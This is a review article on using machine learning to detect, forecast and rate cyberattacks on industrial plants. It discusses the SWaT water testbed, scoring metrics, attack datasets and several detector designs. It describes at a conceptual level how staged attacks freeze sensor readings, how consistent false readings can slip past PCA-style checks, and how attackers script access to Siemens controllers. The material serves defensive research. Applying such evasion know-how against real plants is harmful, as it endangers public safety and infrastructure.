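# Machine Learning for Predicting Cyberattacks and Rating Cyber Risk in Industrial Systems: Methods, Evidence and Failures

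## What is being protected and what is being predicted

Networked computers run most modern factories, power grids and water plants. They read sensors, open valves and start motors, so an intruder who takes control of them can ruin a product, cut off a town's water or injure someone. Researchers use machine learning (models fitted to data instead of hand-written rules) to detect attacks, forecast them and rate how much risk a plant carries. Most of the published measurements concern detection, usually on small laboratory plants. There is much less evidence on forecasting and risk rating, which is easy to miss because the literature tends to call all three "prediction".

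### One water plant, from sensor to archive

iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, runs a small working water-treatment plant for experiments. According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the plant treats about 19 litres a minute in six stages. It stores raw water, doses it with chemicals, filters it through fine membranes, removes chlorine with ultraviolet light and pushes it through reverse-osmosis membranes. The last stage stores the product, and uses the rejected water to clean the filters.

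In the first stage, a motorised valve lets water into a tank, a sensor measures the level, and a pump sends water onward. The sensor sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a fixed program. The PLC opens the valve when the level reaches a low mark and closes it at a high mark, according to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018). The valve and the pump are actuators, the parts that act on the water. Sensor, controller and actuator together make a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

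Each of the six stages has its own PLC. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) workstation monitors all six and can override them, and operators watch the process on screens called human-machine interfaces. A database called the historian archives the readings. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators, recorded once a second for 11 days, for a total of 946,722 rows. These rows are process data. The messages between the PLCs and the workstation are network traffic, which requires different detectors.

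Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's examples range from factories to door locks and building heating. An industrial control system (ICS) is one kind of OT, made up of the controllers, sensors, actuators and operator screens that run one industrial process, such as the water plant's. The industrial internet of things (IIoT) means industrial sensors and machines connected to wider networks. Vibration sensors on the plant's pumps would belong to the IIoT if they sent readings over the internet to a maintenance firm. A cyber-physical system is any system in which software and a physical process act on each other, such as the water plant or, on Goh and colleagues' list, an autonomous vehicle. SWaT is also a testbed, a small plant built for people to attack.

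The control loop depends on accurate readings. In one of their attacks, Goh and colleagues switched off the first-stage pump and fed the PLC a constant level of 700 mm for 12 minutes, intending to overflow the tank. Because that reading is below the high mark, it does not trigger the rule that closes the valve, so water can keep entering while none is pumped out. The readings took nearly two hours to settle after the attack. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* describes a similar attack, intended to run the tank dry and damage the pump. When that attack ended, the level the PLC received dropped suddenly because the true measurement had returned. A detector that uses the same readings does not receive the real water level during such an attack, so it has to find a contradiction among the readings it does receive, such as a flow meter showing water coming in while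 the reported level stays constant.

### Why office security does not carry over

Office computers last three to five years, by NIST's estimate, against 10 to 15 years or longer for OT. Many OT machines run operating systems that their vendors no longer patch. Where a patch does exist, both the vendor and the plant's owner need to test it, and the owner has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, since many of these processes run continuously. Rebooting, the standard office remedy, may be unacceptable. (NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).)

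*Managing cyber risk in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Copic and Leverett, 2019) cites one study in which vendors took 143 days to release patches for operator-screen software in 2016, and another in which owners of internet-connected control devices patched within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. It adds the two figures to get a total delay of 203 days. The sum is rough, because the studies covered different products and the 60 days ran from disclosure rather than from the patch's release, but a delay of months is plausible, and an attacker can use it.

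Industrial systems can also cause physical harm. NIST ranks human safety first in OT and protection of the process second, whereas in an office the confidentiality and integrity of data come first. Even a routine security check can be dangerous. Copic and Leverett recount a case from a 1998 incident record in which a ping sweep, a scan that checks every address on a network for a device, made an idle robot arm swing through 180 degrees while nobody was standing next to it.

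Industrial systems limit how a machine-learning detector can be designed. Controllers may lack the memory to run extra software. Some vendors forbid third-party security products, or withdraw support if the owner installs one without approval. It is safer for the detector to read copies of the data than to query the equipment. A response that halts the process automatically could cause the disruption the attacker wanted.

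### Three tasks called prediction

In machine learning, any model output counts as a prediction, even a statement about the present. Writers on industrial security use the word the same way. *Proactive cybersecurity in industry 4.0* (Alqudhaibi, Albarrak and colleagues, 2026), for example, surveys "threat prediction" in manufacturing and includes early detection among the uses of predictive techniques. But claims about the present and claims about the future need different evidence, so a buyer or reviewer needs to know which kind a system's developers are making.

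Attack detection means judging whether an attack is happening now. To test a detector, researchers run it over a recording in which the start and end of every attack are known, and count hits, misses and false alarms. Goh and colleagues could supply such a recording because they launched the attacks themselves and logged the times and targets.

A forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as that someone will attack a given plant next quarter or will exploit a given software flaw (use it to break in) within 30 days. The forecaster has to commit to that probability before the outcome is known. No single outcome can confirm a forecast of 20%, but over many forecasts of 20%, about one in five of the events should happen. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Forecasts also have to separate the flaws that attackers go on to exploit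 from the rest, because a forecaster who gives every flaw the historical average is well calibrated but does not help anyone decide what to patch first.

A risk rating combines the likelihood of an incident with its consequence. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies the two, so a 2% yearly chance of a stoppage costing $5 million and a 20% chance of one costing $500,000 both give an expected loss of $100,000 a year. To confirm a rating, the analyst needs evidence that incidents happen about as often as stated and that losses are about the stated size. Gathering this evidence is slow because incidents are rare. A plant with a true yearly risk of 2% has roughly an 82% chance of going ten years without an incident, and a plant at 5% has roughly a 60% chance. Ten years without an incident at one site therefore barely distinguish the two risk levels, and an analyst would have to pool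 data from many sites.

Success at one task is little evidence of success at the others. A detector that catches every intrusion into a water plant does not estimate how likely an intrusion is next year or how much it would cost.

### How a model learns, and how to score it

Developers fit a model to training data and test it on separate data, because a model that had only memorised its training examples would still score well on them.

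In supervised learning, the developer trains a model on rows of data labelled "normal" or "attack", and the model learns a boundary between them. This can work well for attacks that resemble the examples, but it is less reliable for unseen attacks, which are types absent from the training data. Few plants have recordings of any attacks to train on.

The common alternative is to learn from normal data only. The SWaT recording suits this approach because it covers seven days without attacks, followed by four days with them. A developer trains a model on the first seven days, for instance to predict the next tank level from recent readings. If the model predicts 640 mm and the sensor reads 700 mm, the 60 mm difference is the residual. The developer converts residuals into an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the moment is, and a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. Such a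 model needs no examples of attacks, but it flags anything unfamiliar, including harmless events. Normal data also varies. Goh and colleagues started from empty tanks, and the first tank took about five hours to reach its operating level, so the attack-free data begins with a start-up period unlike anything later in the recording.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 one-second samples, of which 100 fall within attacks. These counts are invented for illustration:

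| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack samples | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal samples | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of attack samples that the detector catches, 80/100 = 0.80. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, 80/(80 + 198) ≈ 0.29. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that raise an alarm, 198/9,900 = 0.02. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

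F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 160/378 ≈ 0.42

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This mean is closer to the lower of the two, so a detector has a high F1 only if both are high.

About seven in ten of this detector's alarms are false, even with a false-positive rate of only 2%, because normal samples outnumber attack samples 99 to 1. The base rate, meaning the share of all samples that are attacks, is therefore 1%. Accuracy hides this problem. The detector classifies 97.8% of samples correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99%.

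Recall also depends on whether one counts samples or attacks. Suppose the 100 attack samples came from one attack of 80 seconds and another of 20. A detector that flagged all of the first and none of the second would catch 80% of the samples but only half of the attacks. Even the number of attacks can be uncertain. Goh and colleagues count 36 in the SWaT recording, while iTrust's summary of the same 11 days gives 41.

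All of these numbers change when the threshold moves. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, doesn't require choosing one. It equals the probability that a random attack sample scores higher than a random normal sample, with ties counting half. Suppose two attack samples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal samples score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three normal scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the attack sample scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so when attacks are rare, a detector with an excellent AUC can still produce far more false alarms than real ones.

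### The "cognition engine"

In the most ambitious version of the idea, machines would do all three tasks continuously. Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Risk at the Edge*, proposed a self-adapting system built around what they call a cognition engine. It would run at the network edge, on or near the industrial devices, and turn their live data into "predictive cyber risk analytics". Algorithms would use sensor data from connected machines to determine each machine's state, and the system would compare machines to predict their future behaviour. It would report its findings to human users and send corrections to the equipment, which would reconfigure itself.

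The paper gives a good reason for its proposal, which is that existing models of cyber loss treat each organisation alone and leave out the infrastructure it shares with its suppliers. The paper also acknowledges that the proposal carries a danger, because more automation in a tightly connected system creates new openings for attackers and new ways for a failure to spread.

The paper reviews 173 academic and industry papers, compares five industrial strategies (from Germany, Britain, Japan, Russia and an American-led consortium), draws a framework from both, and offers a roadmap for small and medium-sized firms. Its most concrete finding is that none of the five strategies sets out a proper disaster recovery plan. The researchers checked the framework by discussing it with 20 experts from Cisco and Fujitsu. That is a reasonable test of whether the categories make sense to practitioners, but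 it cannot show whether an engine built on them would predict anything. Radanliev and colleagues write that earlier working papers allowed the engine to be "developed, tested and verified", yet they report no test data, error rates or predictive accuracy. A related paper, Radanliev et al. (2020) in *SN Applied Sciences*, sets out a process for a prototype.

*Design of a dynamic and self-adapting system* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2021), which takes the colonisation of Mars as its setting, also reports high accuracies, such as 97.16% for detecting attacks that flood a network with traffic. These accuracies come from other researchers' experiments and measure detection. The paper's own figures are losses from 100,000 simulation runs on assumed parameters. For the "severe" risk level, for example, the authors multiply their baseline attack probability by twenty, which raises the simulated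 losses. More runs would reduce random variation in the results but would not correct any errors in the assumptions. The authors do not compare any forecast with later events, and they say that the findings would probably be "best verified when observed in practice".

Alqudhaibi and colleagues reviewed manufacturing research published since 2010 and still found significant gaps in identifying emerging threats before an attack occurs.

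## Gathering data when attacks are rare

Every detector needs recordings of attacks, at least for testing, and few are public. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024, in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*. They compile the count for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells OT security equipment, and ICS STRIVE, a repository of industrial incidents. They include an attack if it was deliberate, they trust the public disclosure, and it had a physical effect, such as stopping production or damaging equipment, in an industry on their list.

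### What the public count contains

Many of the 57 attacks would not help developers build a detector, even with perfect records, because the count includes attacks that hit only office computers, as long as they disrupted production. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, caused 23 of the 57, according to the OT security analyst Dale Peterson (2026). When ransomware locks the computers that process a factory's orders, the factory can stop without any false sensor readings.

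Ginter and colleagues used to sort incidents by how they caused harm. Historically, about 30% involved control equipment directly, 30% were precautionary shutdowns, 30% occurred because production depended on crippled office systems, and 10% came from trouble at a supplier or customer. The team dropped the breakdown for 2025 because 65% of public reports lacked the necessary detail. If the old 30% share still held, about 17 of the 57 attacks would have reached control equipment.

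A few real incidents resemble testbed attacks. Hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam and stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant. In both cases, they got in through control equipment that the owners had left reachable from the internet.

The yearly totals are weak evidence of trends. Ginter, in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, calls the fall from 76 to 57 the first in six years, while Dale Peterson considers the numbers very small and largely unchanged since 2022. Peterson's view is better supported, because even if attacks arrived independently at a constant rate, two yearly counts would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

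Surveys give far higher figures than the public count. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the one-third figure from a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In the same survey, incidents rose 1.7 times and detection became slower, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026). In a poll of 2,000 business and technology leaders by the security vendor Claroty, 58% reported attacks that affected operations in the past year (*New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators ...*, 2026). The gap between the two surveys suggests that the answer depends heavily on who is asked and what counts as an incident. Still, the public count is clearly a minimum, as its compilers acknowledge. It also leaves out retail chains, so it might miss attacks like the one in *French Supermarket Cyberattack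 Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026), which disrupted refrigeration at about 700 shops.

### Why few attacks leave usable recordings

A developer needs sensor readings or network traffic from before and during the attack, along with the times and the targets. Most plants never collect the traffic. The industrial security company Dragos estimates in *OT Threat Landscape 2026* that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. In 30% of the incidents it investigated in 2025, the investigation began because someone noticed that operations seemed wrong, and in many of those cases nobody had collected the data that could show whether an attacker was involved. Investigators cannot recover that data later because network messages disappear once a device has sent its command, as Dragos notes in *Launched*, the announcement of its annual review.

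Process data has a better chance of surviving because many plants already archive it, but attackers sometimes hit the archive too. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* notes that disruption in 2025 often came through support servers that ran historian (data-archiving) functions. An attack can also destroy the equipment that holds the evidence. Ginter and colleagues recount that in December 2025 Russian attackers broke into more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites, corrupted the firmware of control devices and wiped operator-screen computers. The team left this attack out of its count because the power stayed on.

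When a recording survives, its owner has reasons to keep it private, since it may reveal production schedules, process settings or the configuration of safety systems. Many victims publish only what securities regulators require, which is little more than a name, a date and whether the attack affected "operations".

### Scripts for Siemens controllers

Even a complete archive of past attacks might represent future ones badly. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers are using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers in American plants. The attackers find exposed controllers through internet scanning services. They then use scripts built on snap7, an open-source library for communicating with Siemens controllers, to read and write a controller's memory and program, and disguise these scripts as ordinary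 monitoring tools. According to the agencies, AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed for this work.

The agencies describe reconnaissance and preparation and report no physical damage from the scripts. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) dates the advisory to 19 August and also mentions reports from earlier that month that suspected Iranian state-backed hackers had targeted water systems in several US states.

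Malicious traffic that uses the same library and protocol as legitimate tools may look little like the floods and scans that fill many traffic datasets. The clues that the agencies suggest depend mostly on context, such as a connection from a machine that is not an engineering workstation, or a configuration change with no matching work order. To use them, a developer would have to collect equipment lists and maintenance records with the traffic. In process data, a script that only reads memory leaves no trace. If it later opens a valve, the tank fills just as it would if a person had opened the valve by hand. So the advisory is good evidence that more people can now attack controllers and vary their methods faster, but not that the attacks have new physical effects.

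### The recordings researchers use

With so little from real plants, researchers stage attacks themselves, usually on equipment they built. These six datasets are among the best known:

| Dataset | What it records | Approximate size | Attacks | Who staged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment | 51 sensors and actuators, 11 days | 36 | iTrust, Singapore |
| WADI | Water distribution | 123 sensors and actuators, 16 days | 15 | iTrust, Singapore |
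| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water-treatment rigs linked to a simulated power plant | 59 signals in the first release, more in later ones | 38 in the first release | A South Korean government-funded institute |
| Gas pipeline | Controller messages from a laboratory pipeline | 275,000 records in the later version | Seven categories | Mississippi State University |
| TON_IoT | Device readings, computer logs and network traffic | 22 million network records | Nine types | UNSW Canberra, Australia |
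| Edge-IIoTset | Traffic from more than ten kinds of connected device | 21 million records | 14 types | An international university team |

The attack column uses two different units. For SWaT, WADI and HAI, it gives the number of separate attacks on a process, each with its own start and end. For the other three datasets, it gives the number of attack types, and a single type can produce many records.

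*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 earlier surveys and comparisons and classifies the 83 datasets they cover. About half are general IoT or office-network collections with no industrial structure, so there are far fewer than 83 industrial datasets to choose from. The paper classes TON_IoT and Edge-IIoTset as hybrids of real and simulated equipment, and considers them useful for testing detectors of network attacks but not a substitute for data from an industrial process.

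Only 13 of the 83 datasets (15.7%) come from real operations. Nine of those record general IoT devices or traps set for internet attackers. The other four cover energy management, heating and ventilation, and buildings, and contain no attacks. So none of the 83 datasets records a real attack on a working industrial plant.

The datasets also mostly leave out the early stages of an attack. Disruption of a process or its safeguards appears in 85.5% of them, but only 8.4% follow an intruder across stages, for instance from an office network into the control system. Real intruders usually take that route. Dragos finds that most OT incidents begin outside the OT network, in remote-access services, login systems and internet-facing equipment. The typical dataset therefore gives developers examples of the final minutes of an intrusion but very few of the weeks before it, when a warning would be most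 useful.

The datasets also all lack evidence from the field level, meaning the sensors and actuators themselves. Archives contain the values that controllers received. In the SWaT attack that fed the controller a constant 700 mm, the archive holds that false value instead of the true water level, which a recording from the sensor's own wiring could have supplied.

These percentages describe only the datasets that the surveys covered, and the researchers classified some of them from incomplete descriptions. The imbalances are large enough that a few misclassified datasets would not change the overall pattern.

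### Attacks that look different in each plant

The same two lead researchers looked inside three of the recordings. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, put the signals in SWaT, WADI and HAI on a common scale, cut them into overlapping windows of 60 samples, and scored each window for five kinds of behaviour:

- Drift is |m| × R², where m is the slope of a straight line through the window and R² measures how well the line fits.
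- Spike is the largest jump between neighbouring samples.
- Oscillation is the share of steps at which the signal reverses direction.
- Repetition is the highest correlation between the signal and a copy of itself shifted by 5 to 30 samples.
- Switching is the number of times an actuator changes state.

For each behaviour, they kept the 95th percentile across the plant's signals. An average would have hidden an attack on a few sensors, and a maximum would have been set by any single noisy sensor. However, the score can still miss a disturbance confined to one sensor.

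In HAI, readings jump more during attacks than in normal operation, and the median spike score rises from 1.73 to 2.15. In SWaT it falls from 0.22 to 0.03, because many attacks freeze a reading that would normally fluctuate. A developer who tuned a detector on HAI to flag sudden jumps would therefore be targeting the wrong signal in SWaT. In WADI the spike scores are nearly the same, at 0.14 during attacks and 0.12 in normal operation. WADI's median repetition score is 0.938 in both attack and normal windows, so the researchers' description of the dataset as dominated by repetition probably reflects the plant more than the attacks.

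The researchers also trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to separate attack windows from normal ones. On SWaT, its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) was 85%. When the task also included identifying the dominant behaviour, the score fell to 38%. Identifying the behaviour is harder, and the behaviour labels come from the researchers' own scoring rule, so the drop does not show that the 85% concealed missed attacks, and the researchers warn against reading it that way. They checked the labels only by comparing those for 60 windows with the judgements of two annotators, who had also designed the rule.

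### Fifty thousand samples, 36 attacks

SWaT contains tens of thousands of attack samples, but samples from consecutive seconds of one attack are nearly identical. A detector that catches an attack at 10:05:00 will probably still catch it at 10:05:01, so the second sample adds almost no information about how the detector would handle a different attack.

A standard formula from survey statistics expresses this as an effective sample size:

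n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of samples, m is the number per attack, and ρ is the correlation between detection results within one attack. If 50,000 attack samples are spread evenly over 36 attacks, m is about 1,389. If the detector catches either every sample in an attack or none, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 36. At ρ = 0.5 it is about 72, and even at ρ = 0.1 it is only about 360.

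Now suppose that a detector catches 30 of the 36 attacks, a recall of 83%. The Wilson interval, a common way to put a margin on a proportion from a small sample, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model detects 30 of 36 attacks, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 68% to 92%. Treating the 50,000 samples as independent, with 83% of them detected, would give an interval less than one percentage point wide.

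A margin this wide hides small differences between detectors. Suppose a rival catches the same 30 attacks and three more, giving it a recall of 92%. The two detectors differ on only three attacks, though the gain would look like clear progress in a results table. If they were equally good, all three attacks would favour the same detector one time in four, the same chance as three coin tosses landing alike. A tester would need about 210 separate attacks to narrow the margin on a recall of 83% to about five points either way.

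The formula also assumes that the attacks are a random sample of those the detector will be used against. One group of researchers chose the SWaT attacks for one plant, so the real uncertainty about recall elsewhere is wider than 68% to 92%, and nobody can calculate from the recording how much wider.

The same problem affects the comparison of SWaT, WADI and HAI. The researchers report tiny p-values for many of the differences between normal and attack windows, but their test assumes that the windows are independent. Consecutive windows overlap by half, and the attack windows come from only a few dozen attacks. The larger differences, such as the frozen readings in SWaT, are believable because of their size, but the small ones in WADI are less trustworthy.

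### What each remedy can supply

Staging more attacks is the only remedy that adds real physical responses to real interference. The staff know what they did and when, so they can log each attack's start, end, target and consequence, and when the process began to deviate. Few public datasets have labels that detailed. Staging is slow because the plant has to recover between attacks. SWaT's 36 attacks took four days, and at that pace of nine a day, 210 would take more than three weeks. More days also don't guarantee more variety, since the same staff may keep thinking of similar attacks. Outside attackers help, as at the SWaT hackfest. But no owner will let anyone wreck a working turbine to collect data, and a testbed lacks much of what makes a real plant's data messy, such as maintenance work, operators' habits and a mixture of old and new equipment.

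Developers can simulate large numbers of attacks without endangering people or equipment. They can burst a simulated tank a thousand times overnight, with a different starting level each time, and know the true state of the process throughout. But a simulator reproduces only the physics and faults programmed into it, and its timing and network behaviour can differ from those of real equipment. Detectors often perform worse when moved from simulated data to a physical plant. Outsiders can also rarely check the simulator. One survey that Kampourakis and colleagues reviewed found that only three of 21 virtual testbeds had a public setup or code.

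Synthetic samples are even easier to produce. The simplest method creates a new attack sample by interpolating between two existing ones. This can help a supervised model that would otherwise neglect the rare class, but it can also produce impossible samples. For example, suppose one sample has a level of 700 mm with the pump off (0), and another has a level of 500 mm with the pump on (1). Their midpoint has a level of 600 mm and a pump value of 0.5, a state that the plant cannot be in. Generating more samples from 36 attacks also gives the developer no information about other attacks. Synthetic samples therefore belong in the training data, not the test data.

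A more promising variant, which the meta-review recommends exploring, is to insert artificial attacks into recordings from a working plant, so that the background noise is real and the labels are exact. But the plant in the recording never reacted to the attack. Suppose a developer overwrites a tank's level readings with a constant 700 mm. The recorded controller was responding to the true level, so the valve still closes when the water reaches the high mark, even though the altered data shows 700 mm. In a real attack, the controller would have left the valve open. A detector could learn to spot this inconsistency and score well on attacks that could never happen. The method suits attacks that only read data, or that alter what operators see without affecting the controller. For attacks inside the control loop, the developer also has to simulate the plant's response.

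Pooling data across sites works best for features the sites share. Siemens controllers use the same protocol everywhere, so an attack script recorded at one plant could help another plant recognise the same script. Process behaviour transfers far less well, judging by the contrast between SWaT and HAI, so adding WADI's 15 attacks to SWaT's 36 does not give either plant a sample of 51. Pooling also requires owners to share sensitive recordings. The meta-review proposes agreements that specify how owners anonymise data and how long recipients may keep it, but these would have to be in place before the attacks occur.

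For most plants, the realistic starting point is to train on normal data only. A plant generates this data every second, and the data reflects its own equipment and operators. A few months of it are enough for a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which a dataset from elsewhere cannot provide. Training on normal data also avoids the difficulty supervised detectors have with unseen attacks. However, recall cannot be estimated from normal data, so the developer still needs staged or simulated attacks to test the detector.

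This approach also depends on the normal data containing no attacks. The intruders in the Polish energy sites had access for months before they acted. Anyone who trained a network detector there that autumn could have included the intruders' traffic in the baseline, and the detector would have learned to treat it as normal. A developer can reduce the risk of this problem, called contamination, by checking the recording against maintenance logs and lists of authorised connections before training. The check takes time, and a plant that has never monitored its network may have no such lists.

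## Building a detector from sensor readings

A detector trained on normal process data starts by cleaning and scaling the readings. In the notation of Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, the remaining steps are:

- ŷ_t = F(X_t), the model's estimate of the readings at time t, given its input X_t
- r_t = y_t − ŷ_t, the residuals, one per sensor
- s_t = g(r_1, …, r_t), the anomaly score
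- alarm if s_t > τ, where τ is the threshold

Most papers propose a new model F. They give less attention to data cleaning and the scoring rule g, although these can change the results as much as the model does.

### Cleaning and scaling

Ahmadi-Assalemi, Al-Khateeb and colleagues point out in *Super Learner Ensemble for Anomaly Detection and Cyber-risk Quantification* that broken sensors and network failures leave missing, duplicated and corrupted values in a recording. Developers can fill short gaps and delete duplicates, but readings that seem stuck need more care. Many SWaT attacks freeze a sensor's reading, so a cleaning rule that replaced frozen values would remove the attack from the data.

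Scaling makes readings in different units comparable. Without it, a harmless 5 mm ripple in a tank would count for more than a dangerous change of one pH unit. Developers either map each sensor's training range to 0–1, or subtract the sensor's training mean and divide by its training standard deviation.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, scaled the data to 0–1 and kept one sample every five seconds for SWaT and every ten for WADI. They also dropped unstable sensors, which they identified by measuring the area between each sensor's cumulative distributions in the training and test data. Many SWaT sensors differed greatly between the two, and in WADI they removed twelve. In a simulated water network they had to remove only one of 43 signals. Dropping unstable sensors prevents false alarms, but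 an attacker can then falsify those sensors without affecting the score. Test data isn't available when a detector runs live, so Kravchik and Shabtai suggest comparing the first half of the training data with the second instead.

### Two flow meters on one pipe

Process engineers were already monitoring plants with principal component analysis (PCA) by the early 1990s, according to Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*. PCA finds the directions in which normal readings vary most, and keeps the first few. If the columns of the matrix P are those directions and x is a vector of scaled readings, the reconstruction and its error are

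x̂ = PPᵀx

error = ‖x − x̂‖²

The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction, but divides movement in each by how much normal data varies there. With normal mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe each average 100 litres a minute with a standard deviation of 10, and their readings have a correlation of 0.95. The plant's limits are 70 and 130. If the first meter reads 115 while the second reads 85, both are within the limits. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the pair of readings is (1.5, −1.5).

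A one-component PCA model keeps the direction in which both meters rise and fall together. The pair has no component in that direction, so the model reconstructs it as (0, 0), and the error is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. In normal operation the average error is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which makes this error 90 times the usual one. For two standardised readings with correlation ρ, the Mahalanobis formula becomes

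d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²) = (2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975 = 90

If normal readings follow a bell curve, d² exceeds 13.8 about once in 1,000 samples, so 90 is far outside normal behaviour. If both meters had read 115, d² would have been only 2.3.

The two measures can give different results. If both meters read 140, the PCA error is zero because the pair lies exactly along the retained direction, but d² is 16.4. Engineers who use PCA therefore also monitor how far a reading has moved along the retained directions. But if an attacker makes both meters read 125, the PCA error is still zero and d² is 6.4, both within their limits, so false readings that agree with each other can pass all of these checks.

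The Mahalanobis distance needs more data as sensors are added. With 51 sensors, the developer has to estimate 1,326 variances and covariances. Σ⁻¹ also becomes unstable when two sensors give nearly the same readings. Shi and colleagues handle this with shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one. They also apply the distance to a model's residuals instead of the raw readings, so it can serve as the scoring rule g for any of the models below.

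### Autoencoders, forecasters and graphs

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. Readings that it rebuilds well count as normal. PCA works in a similar way but fits only linear relationships, while an autoencoder can also fit curved ones, such as the relationship between pressure and flow. Both are good at catching combinations of readings that never occur together in normal operation.

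An autoencoder misses any attack that it can rebuild, so a larger network isn't necessarily better. Kravchik and Shabtai tried several elaborate designs and got their best results from the simplest, with a narrow layer half the size of the input. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) reports similar results for transformers, networks that use attention weights to set how much each part of the input counts. Smaller internal sizes worked better for reconstruction, and detection often got worse with longer training. Anomalies in the training data also hurt detection. On a water-quality dataset, training on data with 1.4% anomalies lowered the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guessing, from 0.76 to 0.63.

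A forecaster predicts the next readings from recent ones, so it defines normal behavior by how readings usually change. The classic neural forecaster is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries an internal memory from one sample to the next and can learn that a tank starts to fill shortly after a valve opens. Forecasters are good at catching sudden jumps and events in the wrong order.

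Models that forecast sensor readings from recent ones can miss an attack because those recent readings may already be false. If an attacker raises a reported level by 1 mm a second, a model that predicts one second ahead from the false readings will be wrong by only about 1 mm. Kravchik and Shabtai saw this with convolutional networks, which forecast by sliding short filters along the recording. Networks that modelled each sensor separately mainly caught abrupt changes. Predicting further ahead caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. Modelling related sensors together made detection more complete and accurate. LSTMs are also slow to train on long sequences because they process samples in order.

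The graph deviation network (GDN) adds a map of related sensors. *PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) describes how GDN learns a list of numbers for each sensor, uses these lists to link related sensors, and forecasts each sensor's reading with the help of the sensors linked to it, its neighbours. If an attacker falsifies one sensor's readings but leaves its neighbours alone, the forecast and the reading should diverge. An operator can see which sensor diverged and which neighbours influenced the forecast. However, the links are statistical and may not match the plant's piping.

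Bommireddy and colleagues argue that such models detect replayed readings and small timing shifts only indirectly, because each value can look realistic on its own. Their model converts each window of readings into frequencies and keeps the phase, which records timing. It has 5.3 million parameters and took about seven hours to train on one graphics processor.

### GeCo's equations

An engineer could instead write equations for the process. This is slow work. A group of experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board failed to produce a system model of SWaT after months of trying, according to Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*. Their detector, GeCo, finds equations by search. For each signal, it tries every combination of up to three others in two templates, a weighted sum and a product. It fits the coefficients by least squares and keeps the equation with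 the smallest mean squared error. With two inputs allowed, it found this equation for SWaT's first tank:

level_t = 1.0 × level_(t−1) + 0.192 × inflow_(t−1) − 0.197 × outflow_(t−1) + 0.009

An engineer can check this by eye, since the level stays constant without flow, and water entering raises it about as much as the same amount leaving lowers it. GeCo catches readings that break such a balance, even when the change is slow. It is weaker where its templates fit badly, though developers can add new ones, as the team did for a tank that mixes hot and cold water. Some signals, such as the one for SWaT's backup pump, have no equation linking them to the others. An attacker who consistently falsified nearly all the connected signals could also stay hidden.

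The search becomes expensive as plants grow. With n signals, t templates and at most k inputs, GeCo has to fit

t × n × Σ C(n, i), summed from i = 0 to k

equations, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signals from n. That is 1.77 million fits for SWaT's 48 usable signals and 73.9 million for WADI's 122. On a machine running 128 threads, training took 15.1 hours for SWaT and 46.9 days for WADI. GeCo doesn't always need a long recording, however. On the simulated water network, cutting the training data to a tenth reduced F1 by only 0.002.

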